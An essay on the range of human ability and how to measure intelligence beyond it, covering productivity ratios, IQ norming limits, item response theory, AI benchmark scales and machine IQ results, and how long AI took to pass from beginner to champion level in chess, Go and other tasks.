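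The long tail in these data is mostly slow people, because the time a task takes has no upper limit but can't fall below zero. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) discusses another experiment, in which the Java programmers needed between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17. It reports a ratio of 2.55 between the 75th and 25th percentiles and 3.7 between the 90th and 50th, and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But its 25th percentile is 7.25 hours and its 75th is 18.5, so higher percentiles evidently mean slower programmers. The 3.7 would then mean that a slow programmer took nearly four times as long as a typical one, which is little evidence of how much better than average the good ones are.

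Work time is also only one part of performance. Prechelt warns that in most of his experiments, some people finished early by handing in worse programs. Most participants in the newer studies were computer science students with similar training, so professionals with mixed backgrounds may well differ more.

### Fifty times as many papers

The largest ratios come from science. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became a notorious advocate of eugenics, remarked that people differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or speak. He counted papers regardless of quality, and only those by researchers whom a laboratory had already hired.

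He proposed an explanation that makes the gap less mysterious. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, sets it out. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
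7. have the determination to submit the paper
8. persist in making changes

The rate of publication is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈, where p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second, and so on. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at every hurdle will publish nearly 26 times as much (1.5⁸). A fiftyfold gap requires an advantage of only about 63% at each hurdle, which is well within the range that Wechsler found for simple performances.

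The model also predicts a log-normal distribution, which is roughly what Shockley saw. The sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Multiplying quantities is the same as adding their logarithms, so the logarithm of the product tends towards a bell curve. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on such processes, stresses that a person who is only somewhat better than average at each stage can end up with far more important work than someone who is exactly average at every stage. Conversely, a researcher with brilliant ideas who never submits a paper has an output of zero.

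If researchers' abilities at the eight hurdles were independent, only 1 researcher in 256 would be above average at all of them. General intelligence should make this combination more common, because it helps with several hurdles. But submitting a paper and putting up with a hostile referee depend more on temperament, so even a precise count of papers would be a poor measure of intelligence.

Other models also fit publication counts. Zener (1968) matched the output of 161 men who had written 258 papers with a model that multiplies three factors. He identified these as curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, the qualities he had long told his students they would need. The fit doesn't show what the factors are, and Zener admitted that identifying them remained a problem. Another possible explanation is that early success leads to later success. An early paper brings a researcher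 money, students and collaborators, who help to produce more papers, so two people of equal ability can end up with very different publication counts.

Shockley offered a second explanation, in which thinking power is log-normal because of the way a brain combines associations. In that case researchers may be far apart in their ability to think, whereas if the hurdles explain the distribution, they may be close together in every ability and still differ fiftyfold in output. We can't tell from publication counts alone which explanation is right.

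In 2012, O'Boyle and Aguinis extended the argument beyond the laboratory to researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They argued that individual performance follows a power law, a distribution with an even heavier upper tail than the log-normal, so that a small elite accounts for much of the total. *Leaky Pipelines* notes that people who fit power laws don't always compare them carefully with log-normals, which sometimes fit better. Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 that the choice of measure can create the skew. If one counts major awards, for instance, nearly everyone gets zero, including many excellent performers. Studying only an elite has a similar effect, because even a perfect bell curve is lopsided at its top end. Among people with an IQ above 130, far more score 131 than 150.

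### Clearing the bar

Pass-or-fail scoring can greatly exaggerate differences in ability, and counting awards is an extreme case. Wechsler's high jumpers differed by a factor of two in the height they could clear. If an official set the bar at 1.5 metres and recorded only who cleared it, a jumper whose limit was 1.51 metres would succeed every time and one whose limit was 1.49 metres never would, so the ratio between their scores would be infinite.

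Hard exams work in much the same way. AI Impacts cites a year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The students who scored zero were mostly good enough at mathematics to enter, so comparing their scores with the winner's doesn't show how many times better the winner was. The questions were too hard to show differences in ability among them. An easier exam would have spread out their scores and bunched the best students' scores near full marks.

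A task with many steps can turn a modest advantage into nearly a pass-or-fail difference. Suppose a job has ten independent steps, all of which must go right. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while one who gets each step right 80% of the time completes it about 11% of the time. The better worker is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed on a single step but 5.6 times as likely to complete all ten. Over twenty steps, the success rates are about 36% and 1%, a ratio of 31.

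Mistakes in real work can do less harm than in this example, because people find and fix them. They can also do more harm, because a misunderstanding at the start may spoil every later step. The example still helps explain why performance differs more in complex jobs than in simple ones. It also explains why there is no single answer to how many times better one particular worker is than another, since the ratio between them grows without limit as the task gets longer.

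### Small gaps in ability, large gaps in output

AI Impacts treats tenfold differences in science and programming as a sign that the distance from mediocrity to genius is many times greater than the distance below mediocrity, but cautions that learning, non-cognitive skills and narrow abilities may explain much of these differences. This caveat is very important because, under the multiplicative model, people who differ modestly in several useful respects should differ greatly in output. Large gaps in output are therefore weak evidence that people differ widely in general intelligence. The gaps are still good evidence that the differences between people matter, since output is what matters to an employer or a scientific field.

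Wechsler's small ratios are equally weak evidence for the opposite view. They come from tasks that nearly everyone can do, and he did not give the same tasks to chimpanzees. To show that the human range is narrow compared with the distance to other animals, a researcher would need to test humans and other animals on the same task, with a measure that has a true zero.

It is even harder to infer from these ratios how far a mind could surpass the best people, because every ratio compares people with other people. Any limit that does appear usually comes from the task or the sample. Zener's model has a maximum of 13 papers per man, but he calculated it from the average output of the 161 men he was studying, so it isn't a limit on research itself. In the ten-step job, a perfect worker would succeed only 1.7 times as often as the one who is 95% reliable at each step, since nobody can complete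 more than 100% of jobs. In a hundred-step job, the perfect worker would succeed about 170 times as often.

Shockley's model of eight hurdles puts a similar limit on how far anyone can exceed the average researcher. If an average researcher clears each hurdle 80% of the time, someone who always cleared all eight would publish about six times as much from the same number of attempts. But a mind that could attempt a thousand times as many problems, or think of problems nobody else had thought of, would have advantages that the eight probabilities don't include.

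## Can IQ points describe a mind beyond the human range?

Writers sometimes credit an imagined superintelligence with an IQ of 300 or 1,000, but IQ has no unit that corresponds to the centimetre. Test makers calculate scores from people's ranks, and there are no ranks above the top-ranked person. Height can be measured far beyond the human range. A tall male giraffe reaches about 5.5 metres, more than 50 standard deviations above the average man, and the comparison makes sense because centimetres apply to giraffes as well as to men.

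### From right answers to a bell curve

Suppose a test maker gives 60 questions to 1,000 thirty-year-olds who represent the population. This group is the norming sample. Turning a count of right answers into an IQ then takes four steps:

1. Count the right answers. One woman gets 41.
2. Find her rank. She beats 841 of the 1,000, or about 84%.
3. Find the point on a standard bell curve with 84% of the area below it. That point is one SD above the mean.
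4. Multiply the number of SD by 15 and add 100. Her IQ is 115.

As a formula,

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of the sample that a person beats and Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a number of SD on the bell curve. A man who gets 52 right and beats 977 people is two SD above the mean, so his IQ is 130. If he had solved only three more questions than the woman and still beaten 977 people, his IQ would be the same.

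*Continuous norming of psychometric tests* (Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary, 2019) describes this as the usual route from raw scores through percentiles to IQ. When a test has several parts, the conversion may happen twice. In *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training*, researchers converted each person's result on every task, added up the converted scores, then ranked the totals and converted those too.

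Step 3 produces a bell curve whatever the raw scores look like. The distribution of wealth is extremely lopsided, but the same four steps would give everyone in the world "wealth quotients" that followed a bell curve around 100. The richest person alive would score about 195 and the second richest about 193, whether their fortunes differed by a dollar or a hundred billion dollars.

The bell shape of IQ has some basis in reality, since intelligence seems to depend on many small influences, and the sum of such influences tends to follow a bell curve. Older scores, which were based on mental age rather than rank, were also roughly bell-shaped in the 1937 norming sample of the Stanford–Binet test. But Lenhard and colleagues point out that test makers usually assume that the underlying ability is normally distributed, while raw scores often are not. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because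 raw scores are the only evidence about the underlying ability, and the shape of their distribution changes with the choice of questions.

### One person in eight billion

The bell curve gives the rarity of any score. If Q(z) is the share of people who score more than z SD above the mean, a population of N people should include N × Q(z) such people. Setting N × Q(z) to one gives the score that only one person should exceed.

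| Population | SD above the mean | IQ that one person should reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 146 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 171 |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 6.3 | 195 |
| 100 billion (roughly everyone who has ever lived) | 6.7 | 201 |
| 9 trillion | 7.3 | 210 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 13.3 | 300 |
| 10⁷⁸⁴ | 60 | 1,000 |

Counting everyone who has ever lived, rather than only people alive today, raises the top IQ score by only about six points. An IQ of 300 would be the highest in a population of 10⁴⁰, and for an IQ of 1,000 the population would have to exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe by some 700 orders of magnitude. No one holds either rank. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, the physicist Stephen Hsu writes of people 100 standard deviations above average, but he doubts that IQ scores have any meaning in that range.

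If a machine took the same test as everyone alive and beat them all, it would rank first among eight billion and one, and its IQ would be about 195. It would get that score whether it solved one more question than the best human or a million more. If only a million randomly chosen people remained and the test were normed again on them, the highest human IQ would fall from about 195 to about 171, although none of them had become less able. The human range in IQ points therefore depends partly on how many people there are.

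### Where the tests run out

Real tests stop far short of 195. The highest score on most of them is 160, which about 1 person in 32,000 should reach, and the norming samples are much smaller than 32,000. The fifth edition of the Wechsler test for children used a sample of 2,200. On a bell curve, about one of those children should score 150 or more on any single scale. *Extended Norms*, the publisher's technical report (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), reports that 16 of them reached 150 on at least one of the test's several composite scores.

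The report extends the scale for highly gifted children. It raises the maximum score on each part of the test from 19 points, three SD above the mean, to 28, six SD above. Composite scores can go as high as 210. Taken literally, a score of 210 means one person in nine trillion, which no sample could confirm because far fewer people than that have ever lived. Raiford and colleagues tried the new norms on 108 children whom psychologists had identified as highly gifted. About 43% of them got a higher full-scale IQ than before, but the top score rose only from 156 to 162, still far below 210.

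A child can also run out of questions. The vocabulary part has a maximum raw score of 54. A child who has just turned six needs a raw score of 49 to get the full 28 points, but an eleven-year-old who scores 54 gets only 23 points, because more children of that age know the hard words. If two eleven-year-olds both get every question right, the test can't show which of them knows more words.

When a test is too easy for gifted children, psychologists have long given them one meant for older children. Warne (2012) describes how Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford–Binet, gave an eighth-grade achievement test to 100 high-IQ children with an average age of just under ten. Terman explained that gifted eighth-graders would not have suited his study because too many would have scored at or near the maximum. Testing above a child's level works because the harder questions are about right for older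 children. No such older group exists for exceptional adults, and questions hard enough for a superintelligence would be too hard even for them.

Scores near the top are also the least accurate. Lenhard and colleagues fitted one common family of curves to reading and vocabulary data and found that the curves deviated systematically from the data at both ends. In their simulations, norming methods differed most when a test was too easy or too hard and when people were far from average. Small norming groups can distort scores even in the middle of the range. *Continuous Norming Approaches* opens with the case of a child who gains six IQ points just by ageing a month. A very high score is also usually due partly to luck. Children had to score above 140 to join Terman's main gifted group, and when researchers retested 503 of them at high school age, their scores had dropped nine points on average.

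### Measuring ability by the odds of success

One way to escape from ranks is to compare people with questions instead of with each other. This is the idea behind item response theory, which many modern tests use. In a common version, the chance that someone solves a question is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, a person one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance, and a person two units above it has an 88% chance.

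This scale can in principle extend past the best human. A test maker could add harder questions, estimate their difficulty from the few people who sometimes solve them, and then use those questions to calibrate still harder ones. But somebody or something has to solve each question some of the time. If a test-taker answers every question correctly, the estimate of θ is infinite, because a perfect result is always a little more likely at a higher θ. The unit usually depends on people too, since analysts commonly set the mean of θ in their sample to 0 and its SD to 1. In clinical use, the final scores may still be ranks. *Advancing Pediatric Cognitive Health*, which developed norms for Colombian children and adolescents, estimated θ for each child and then converted the estimates into percentile ranks.

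The Rasch model is a simpler version in which every question has the same value of a, so a one-unit difference in ability always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The W score on the Woodcock–Johnson tests works this way. A score of 500 is defined as the typical performance of a ten-year-old, and every 10 points triples the odds. If a child has a 50% chance on some question, a child 10 points higher has a 75% chance and one 20 points higher has a 90% chance. Elo ratings in chess rest on much the same idea, with opponents in place of questions.

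W scores have equal steps only in the sense that steps of the same size multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Someone could instead define ability as e^θ, so that tripling the odds means tripling the ability, and "no ability" would be a true zero. The step from 530 to 560 equals the step from 500 to 530 on the first version but is 27 times as large on the second. Both versions predict the same answers to every question, so no test result could show which is right. So even with this scale, we can't tell whether Einstein was a little or a lot further above the average person than the average person is above a child.

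The formula also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. This is roughly true of people but not of a pocket calculator, which multiplies two eight-digit numbers as easily as 2 × 2 and can't answer any question in words. Its θ would be very high if estimated from arithmetic and very low if estimated from conversation, and a single number in between would predict neither result.

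### Clocks and mistakes

Reaction time is measured in milliseconds, a physical unit that applies equally to people, mice and machines. The psychologist Arthur Jensen promoted such measurements for this reason. Test makers usually discard this advantage. In the training study mentioned above, researchers reversed the reaction times so that higher meant better and then converted them to ranks, so the final scores were no longer in milliseconds.

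Keeping reaction times in milliseconds would not help much, though. People who react quickly tend to score somewhat better on intelligence tests, but the relationship is modest, and even a device as simple as a burglar alarm reacts faster than any person. Timing harder problems comes closer to measuring intelligence, but the ratio between two minds' speeds then depends on the problem. A computer might be a billion times as fast as a mathematician at long division but only ten times as fast at finding a proof, and if the mathematician never finds the proof, there is no ratio to calculate.

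Error rates also have a true zero, and AI developers often use them. But the scale ends at zero errors, so a system that makes no mistakes on a test can't improve its score, even if it could become more intelligent. Freedom to Tinker, a blog on technology policy, adds that even a steady exponential fall in the error rate brings ever smaller gains in value, because fewer mistakes remain to be removed.

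### An average over every possible task

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious scale in 2007. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, meaning anything that acts and receives observations and rewards. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is a task, which includes the surroundings and the rule for giving rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect on the task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the task, so 2^(−K) gives simpler tasks more weight. The sum covers every task a computer could simulate.

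A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one with a 20-bit description about 1 in a million. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.1 on the second, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. A has the higher total because the simpler task counts about a thousand times as much. The weights have to shrink as descriptions get longer, or the sum over infinitely many tasks would have no finite value.

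This scale doesn't depend on people, and it has a maximum. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, calls AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, the endpoint of machine intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, but better and better systems could approach it.

Nobody can calculate the score of an ordinary agent exactly either, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method exists for finding K. Proving that a program is the shortest description of a task requires ruling out every shorter program, and for some of those there is no way to tell whether they will ever stop. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a task that takes 10 bits to describe in one language may take 1,000 in another. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, called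 the measure "entirely subjective" for this reason. With a suitably contrived language, even a very unintelligent program can score close to the maximum.

Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as a loose guide, and they explain what counts as superintelligence by comparing it with people. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that needs at most a tenth of the time. They exclude later technology because the experts might use it to build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. The unit is a year of an expert's work, which is easy to understand and can describe abilities far beyond any individual's. But adding experts doesn't help equally with every problem. A thousand chess amateurs who vote on each move are not a thousand times as good as one of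 them. The scale also has no value for a problem that no group of people could ever solve.

### Scales made for AI systems

Researchers who evaluate AI need a measure they can calculate. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge. Each scale starts at level 0 and has written descriptions for levels up to 5 and beyond. A language model assigns each test question a level on every scale. A system's ability on one scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time, so its score doesn't depend on which other systems took the test.

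The written descriptions define the unit, so the step from level 3 to level 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. The people who write them also have to understand what the hardest questions demand. That should be possible for a mind somewhat better than the best humans, but it becomes doubtful for one that works on problems nobody can follow. This method has an advantage over IQ because it gives a profile instead of a single score, and Zhou and colleagues could use that profile to predict success on questions a system hadn't seen.

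The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI, into a single number. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relates them with the same S-shaped formula as item response theory. It can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link those tests. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. These numbers look like IQs, but they aren't based on ranks among people.

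The index has no built-in maximum, so it can continue past human level for as long as researchers write benchmarks that the best models sometimes fail. Genewein and colleagues consider this way of combining benchmarks a sound basis for extrapolating progress. But the index's zero point is arbitrary, and a gap of 20 points describes only the difference between two models under this formula and these benchmarks. It doesn't measure how far either model is from an average person or from Einstein.

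### When machines take IQ tests

Despite these difficulties, people keep giving IQ tests to machines. The website TrackingAI uses the public test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, and a second test that it keeps off the internet. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), an article in a Croatian technology magazine, the public test has 35 visual puzzles. Models that can process images get the puzzles themselves, and the others get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may repeat the question up to ten times.

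CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test when it came out in 2025, but 116 on the unpublished one. Part of the gap may exist because the training data contained the public puzzles or discussions of them, though the unpublished test could also be harder. By July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 had reached 136 on the unpublished test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). The best score on questions that models are unlikely to have seen therefore rose by at least 20 points, so memorised answers can't explain most of the progress.

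The scores also depend heavily on how a model receives the puzzles. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, a Turkish newspaper article, lists results on the public test from April 2026:

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
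| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank in the top 3% of people when the questions are described in words and in the bottom 12% when they are shown as images. Its low score with images probably reflects trouble with seeing more than with reasoning, since a verbal description already identifies the shapes. GPT-5.4 Pro has the opposite pattern, and a score of 73 from such a strong model may indicate a fault in the testing. Either way, it is hard to say what "the IQ" of these models is. Mensa Norway's test has a maximum score of 145, so the two highest-scoring models may have reached its ceiling.

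In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that scored near the human average on several IQ tests, though it could only continue number series and handle a few other standard types of puzzle. When the psychologist Douglas Detterman later proposed IQ tests as a challenge for AI, Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012) that test makers had chosen the questions for people, whose other abilities could be taken for granted.

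Grip strength is similarly a fair guide to an elderly person's general health, because muscles, nerves and heart tend to decline together. A vice has a stronger grip than any person, but we can't infer anything about its health from that. An IQ test samples a few abilities that are easy to score, and the score is informative because, in people, those abilities correlate with many others. That correlation was found in brains that share one design and grow up in broadly similar ways. A machine with a different design and different training material may have the tested abilities without the others.

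### Uneven minds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, so any overall score requires choosing a list of tasks and a weight for each. They write that one reasonable set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score. On this view, Legg and Hutter's preference for simple tasks is one of many possible choices.

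The philosophers call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", with both superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same subject. A high IQ score therefore can't establish that a machine has broad ability. They also argue that a strange failure doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made an error that no person would make, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Developers still treat such lapses as a practical problem. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when testers repeat or slightly change them.

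Chilson and Schwitzgebel may overstate how much information a single number loses, which is partly an empirical question. AI models that do better at mathematics tend to do better at programming and science questions too, presumably because larger models with more training improve at many things together. Epoch's index would be useless without this kind of correlation between benchmarks. So AI systems have something like a general factor, though it needn't be the same one as in people, and a model's place on it doesn't translate into an IQ.

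The choice of weights also matters only when two minds have different strengths. If a chess program beats a person at chess but loses at everything else, which of them ranks as smarter depends on the weights. A machine that beat every person at every task would rank higher under any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely as long as machines and brains work differently, and they expect people to keep some advantages. But a machine like this is close to the usual definition of superintelligence, and researchers could establish that it was smarter than any human without an IQ score, by comparing performance task by task. The size of its lead would still depend on the tasks and the scale they chose.

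## How long did machines take to pass from ordinary to best human performance?

We can use the history of AI to measure the range of human ability without an intelligence test. For many games, we can look up when a machine first played as well as a beginner and when a machine first outplayed the champion. If the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of intelligence, as the narrow-range argument claims, machines should have progressed quickly from beginner level to outplaying the champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is one of a set of short studies that estimate both dates for several tasks.

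### Forty-nine years of chess

Chess has the best data because its players have Elo ratings, which get their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings should each score 50%. If A is 400 points ahead, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91%, so A should score ten points for every point that B scores. A lead of 800 points makes it a hundred to one. Ratings have meaning only among players who face each other or share opponents, so a rating that a program earned against other programs may not match the human scale exactly.

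AI Impacts takes 800 as a beginner's chess rating and Magnus Carlsen's 2882 as the human record. It gives a rating of about 800 to what was probably the first complete chess program, from 1957, so machines seem to have reached beginner level as soon as they could play at all. The program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006, so machines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the human record. (IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but a player can win a short match against someone with a higher rating.) The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 by about 1950.

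These dates imply an average gain of about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. Averages over such long periods hide much of the variation from year to year, but there is no sign that progress slowed once machines had no stronger human players to learn from.

### Draughts, Go, StarCraft and photographs

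The other cases have less reliable dates, and the crossing times vary widely:

| Task | Ordinary level | Top level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

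For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers a starting date of 1956 from a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television that year. It gives 1961 as a more certain date by which machines had reached beginner level, which would still leave 33 years before the program Chinook became world champion in 1994. Chinook took the title after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. It never beat him, so 1994 may be a little early as the date when machines matched the best human. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position. No opponent can beat a program that plays this way, so machines reached a hard limit in draughts only 13 years after Chinook became champion.

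The date when machines surpassed the best human Go player has to be estimated. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but their three-game match was too short to establish who was stronger. A version from that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that if the May version would have won even 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half against him.

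The StarCraft figure is the least certain of the game results. Korzekwa (2020) dates beginner-level play by machines to the game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018, but he ranked about 13th in that year's championship standings, and they played the game's sequel. AlphaStar's performance also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

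Image recognition fits the narrow-range argument best. In the ImageNet contest, a program names what a picture shows and gets five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) asked five people to try it, and the median person got 19% wrong. Computer vision took more than 14 years to beat that, until AlexNet got 15.3% wrong in 2012. Only three years later, another program got 4.5% wrong, beating the 5.1% scored by the better of two people who had trained for the task. But nobody devotes their life to labelling photographs as Carlsen has to chess, so the best a person could do might be much better than 5.1%. Almost everyone is also good at recognising objects, so people's scores should be close together.

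Even a small gap in performance can take years to close. Programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below the level of human experts and took around ten years to match them, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. On the quiz show Jeopardy, machines went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years. AI Impacts guesses that going from beginner level to beating the best would have taken at least a decade, but it has no data on beginners. Such data is often missing because, for some tasks, researchers test machines only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found.

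### Why years are a poor measure of distance

The time machines took to pass from ordinary to best human performance measures the gap between those levels only if we know how fast the machines were improving. Chess programmers in 1957 had weak computers and few colleagues. If chips had improved twice as fast, machines would have passed Carlsen's level sooner, but the gap in skill between him and a beginner would have been the same.

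The crossing is also hard to measure in computing power, because programs improved along with hardware. Each doubling of computing power adds 30 to 60 points to a chess program's rating. If computing power doubled every two years, it doubled about 25 times during the 49 years of the crossing, which would account for 750 to 1,500 of the 2,100 points. The rest must have come from better programs. Covering the whole distance with hardware alone would have taken at least 35 doublings, or more than 30 billion times as much computing power.

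*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that the computing power used by Go programs has grown on that scale, about a hundred-billion-fold since 1990. Each tenfold increase went with an average gain of 246 rating points, so a 400-point gain took about 42 times as much computing power. But differences in computing power explained only 49% of the differences in the programs' performance. Two programs with the same hardware could differ widely in rating, and the computing power needed to gain a rating point depends on who writes the program and when.

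Rating points avoid these problems because they describe only how well someone plays. Like W scores, though, they can make the same gap look small or enormous, depending on whether one counts points or odds. The champion's lead over a beginner is about 2,100 points, or just over five steps of 400. Each step multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one could also say the champion is about 160,000 times as strong. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same conversion for machines. If a rating rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in computing power, then strength, expressed as odds, is multiplied by the same factor each time, about four in Go. The same game results can therefore show steady progress when charted in points and explosive progress when charted in odds. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that winning chances,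 in either form, have no meaning outside contests.

In rating points, the human range in chess is about three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and the best program of 2020. In Go, machines surpassed people by much more. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5135, while the human champion Shin Jinseo is rated about 3800, a gap that implies he would win about one game in 2,000.

### AlphaZero's four hours

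AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, crossed the human range of chess in less than an afternoon. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result. The program used these to search ahead and pick moves for both sides. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its forecasts closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to what the search had favoured. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games for further training.

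AlphaZero began by playing random moves. After four hours it was ahead of Stockfish, a champion chess program that was already far better than any human. It passed the best program for shogi, or Japanese chess, in under two hours. In Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero needed only four hours mainly because its computer was so large, so the short time is weaker support for a narrow human range than it appears. It generated its games on 5,000 specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. By the end of the four hours, its network had trained on about 1.2 billion positions, counting repeats. A person who studied a position every ten seconds for ten hours a day would need over 900 years to see as many.

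More importantly, people took 49 years to work out how to build a superhuman chess machine, while the four hours are only how long one finished design took to learn. Similarly, a modern racing car goes from 0 to 200 km/h in about five seconds, but engineers needed some twenty years after the first car to build one that could reach that speed at all. According to the narrow-range argument, developers who have matched the village idiot have almost matched Einstein. That prediction is about development time, so AlphaZero is no evidence for it.

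The second kind could still matter a great deal. If developers found a method that learned everything as efficiently as AlphaZero learned chess, a system might start training below the village idiot and finish above Einstein without anyone having used a version in between. AlphaZero could learn this way because chess has exact rules and a definite result, so it could produce unlimited practice for itself. Mathematics and programming come fairly close, since a computer can check a formal proof or run a test. Biology is less suited to this kind of learning because biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

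AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% corresponds to a rating lead of only 100 points, which may understate how much better AlphaZero played. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale at the top level of chess.

### Language models since 2022

The older cases are programs that each did one thing. Language models are a better test of the diagram because the same model can write code, answer science questions and solve puzzles, and for some of these tasks there are good data on how well people do.

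In programming contests, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median competitor in early 2022. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university contest, where the best student team solved 11. Machines therefore took about three and a half years to go from the middle of the field to the top. However, the two contests differ, and even a median competitor programs far better than most people.

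AI progressed at a similar pace in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one short of a gold medal. A year later, systems from DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35, enough for gold, though five students got full marks. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. A preview of o3, from OpenAI's separate line of reasoning models, scored 76% that December, somewhat above the average person's score on similar puzzles.

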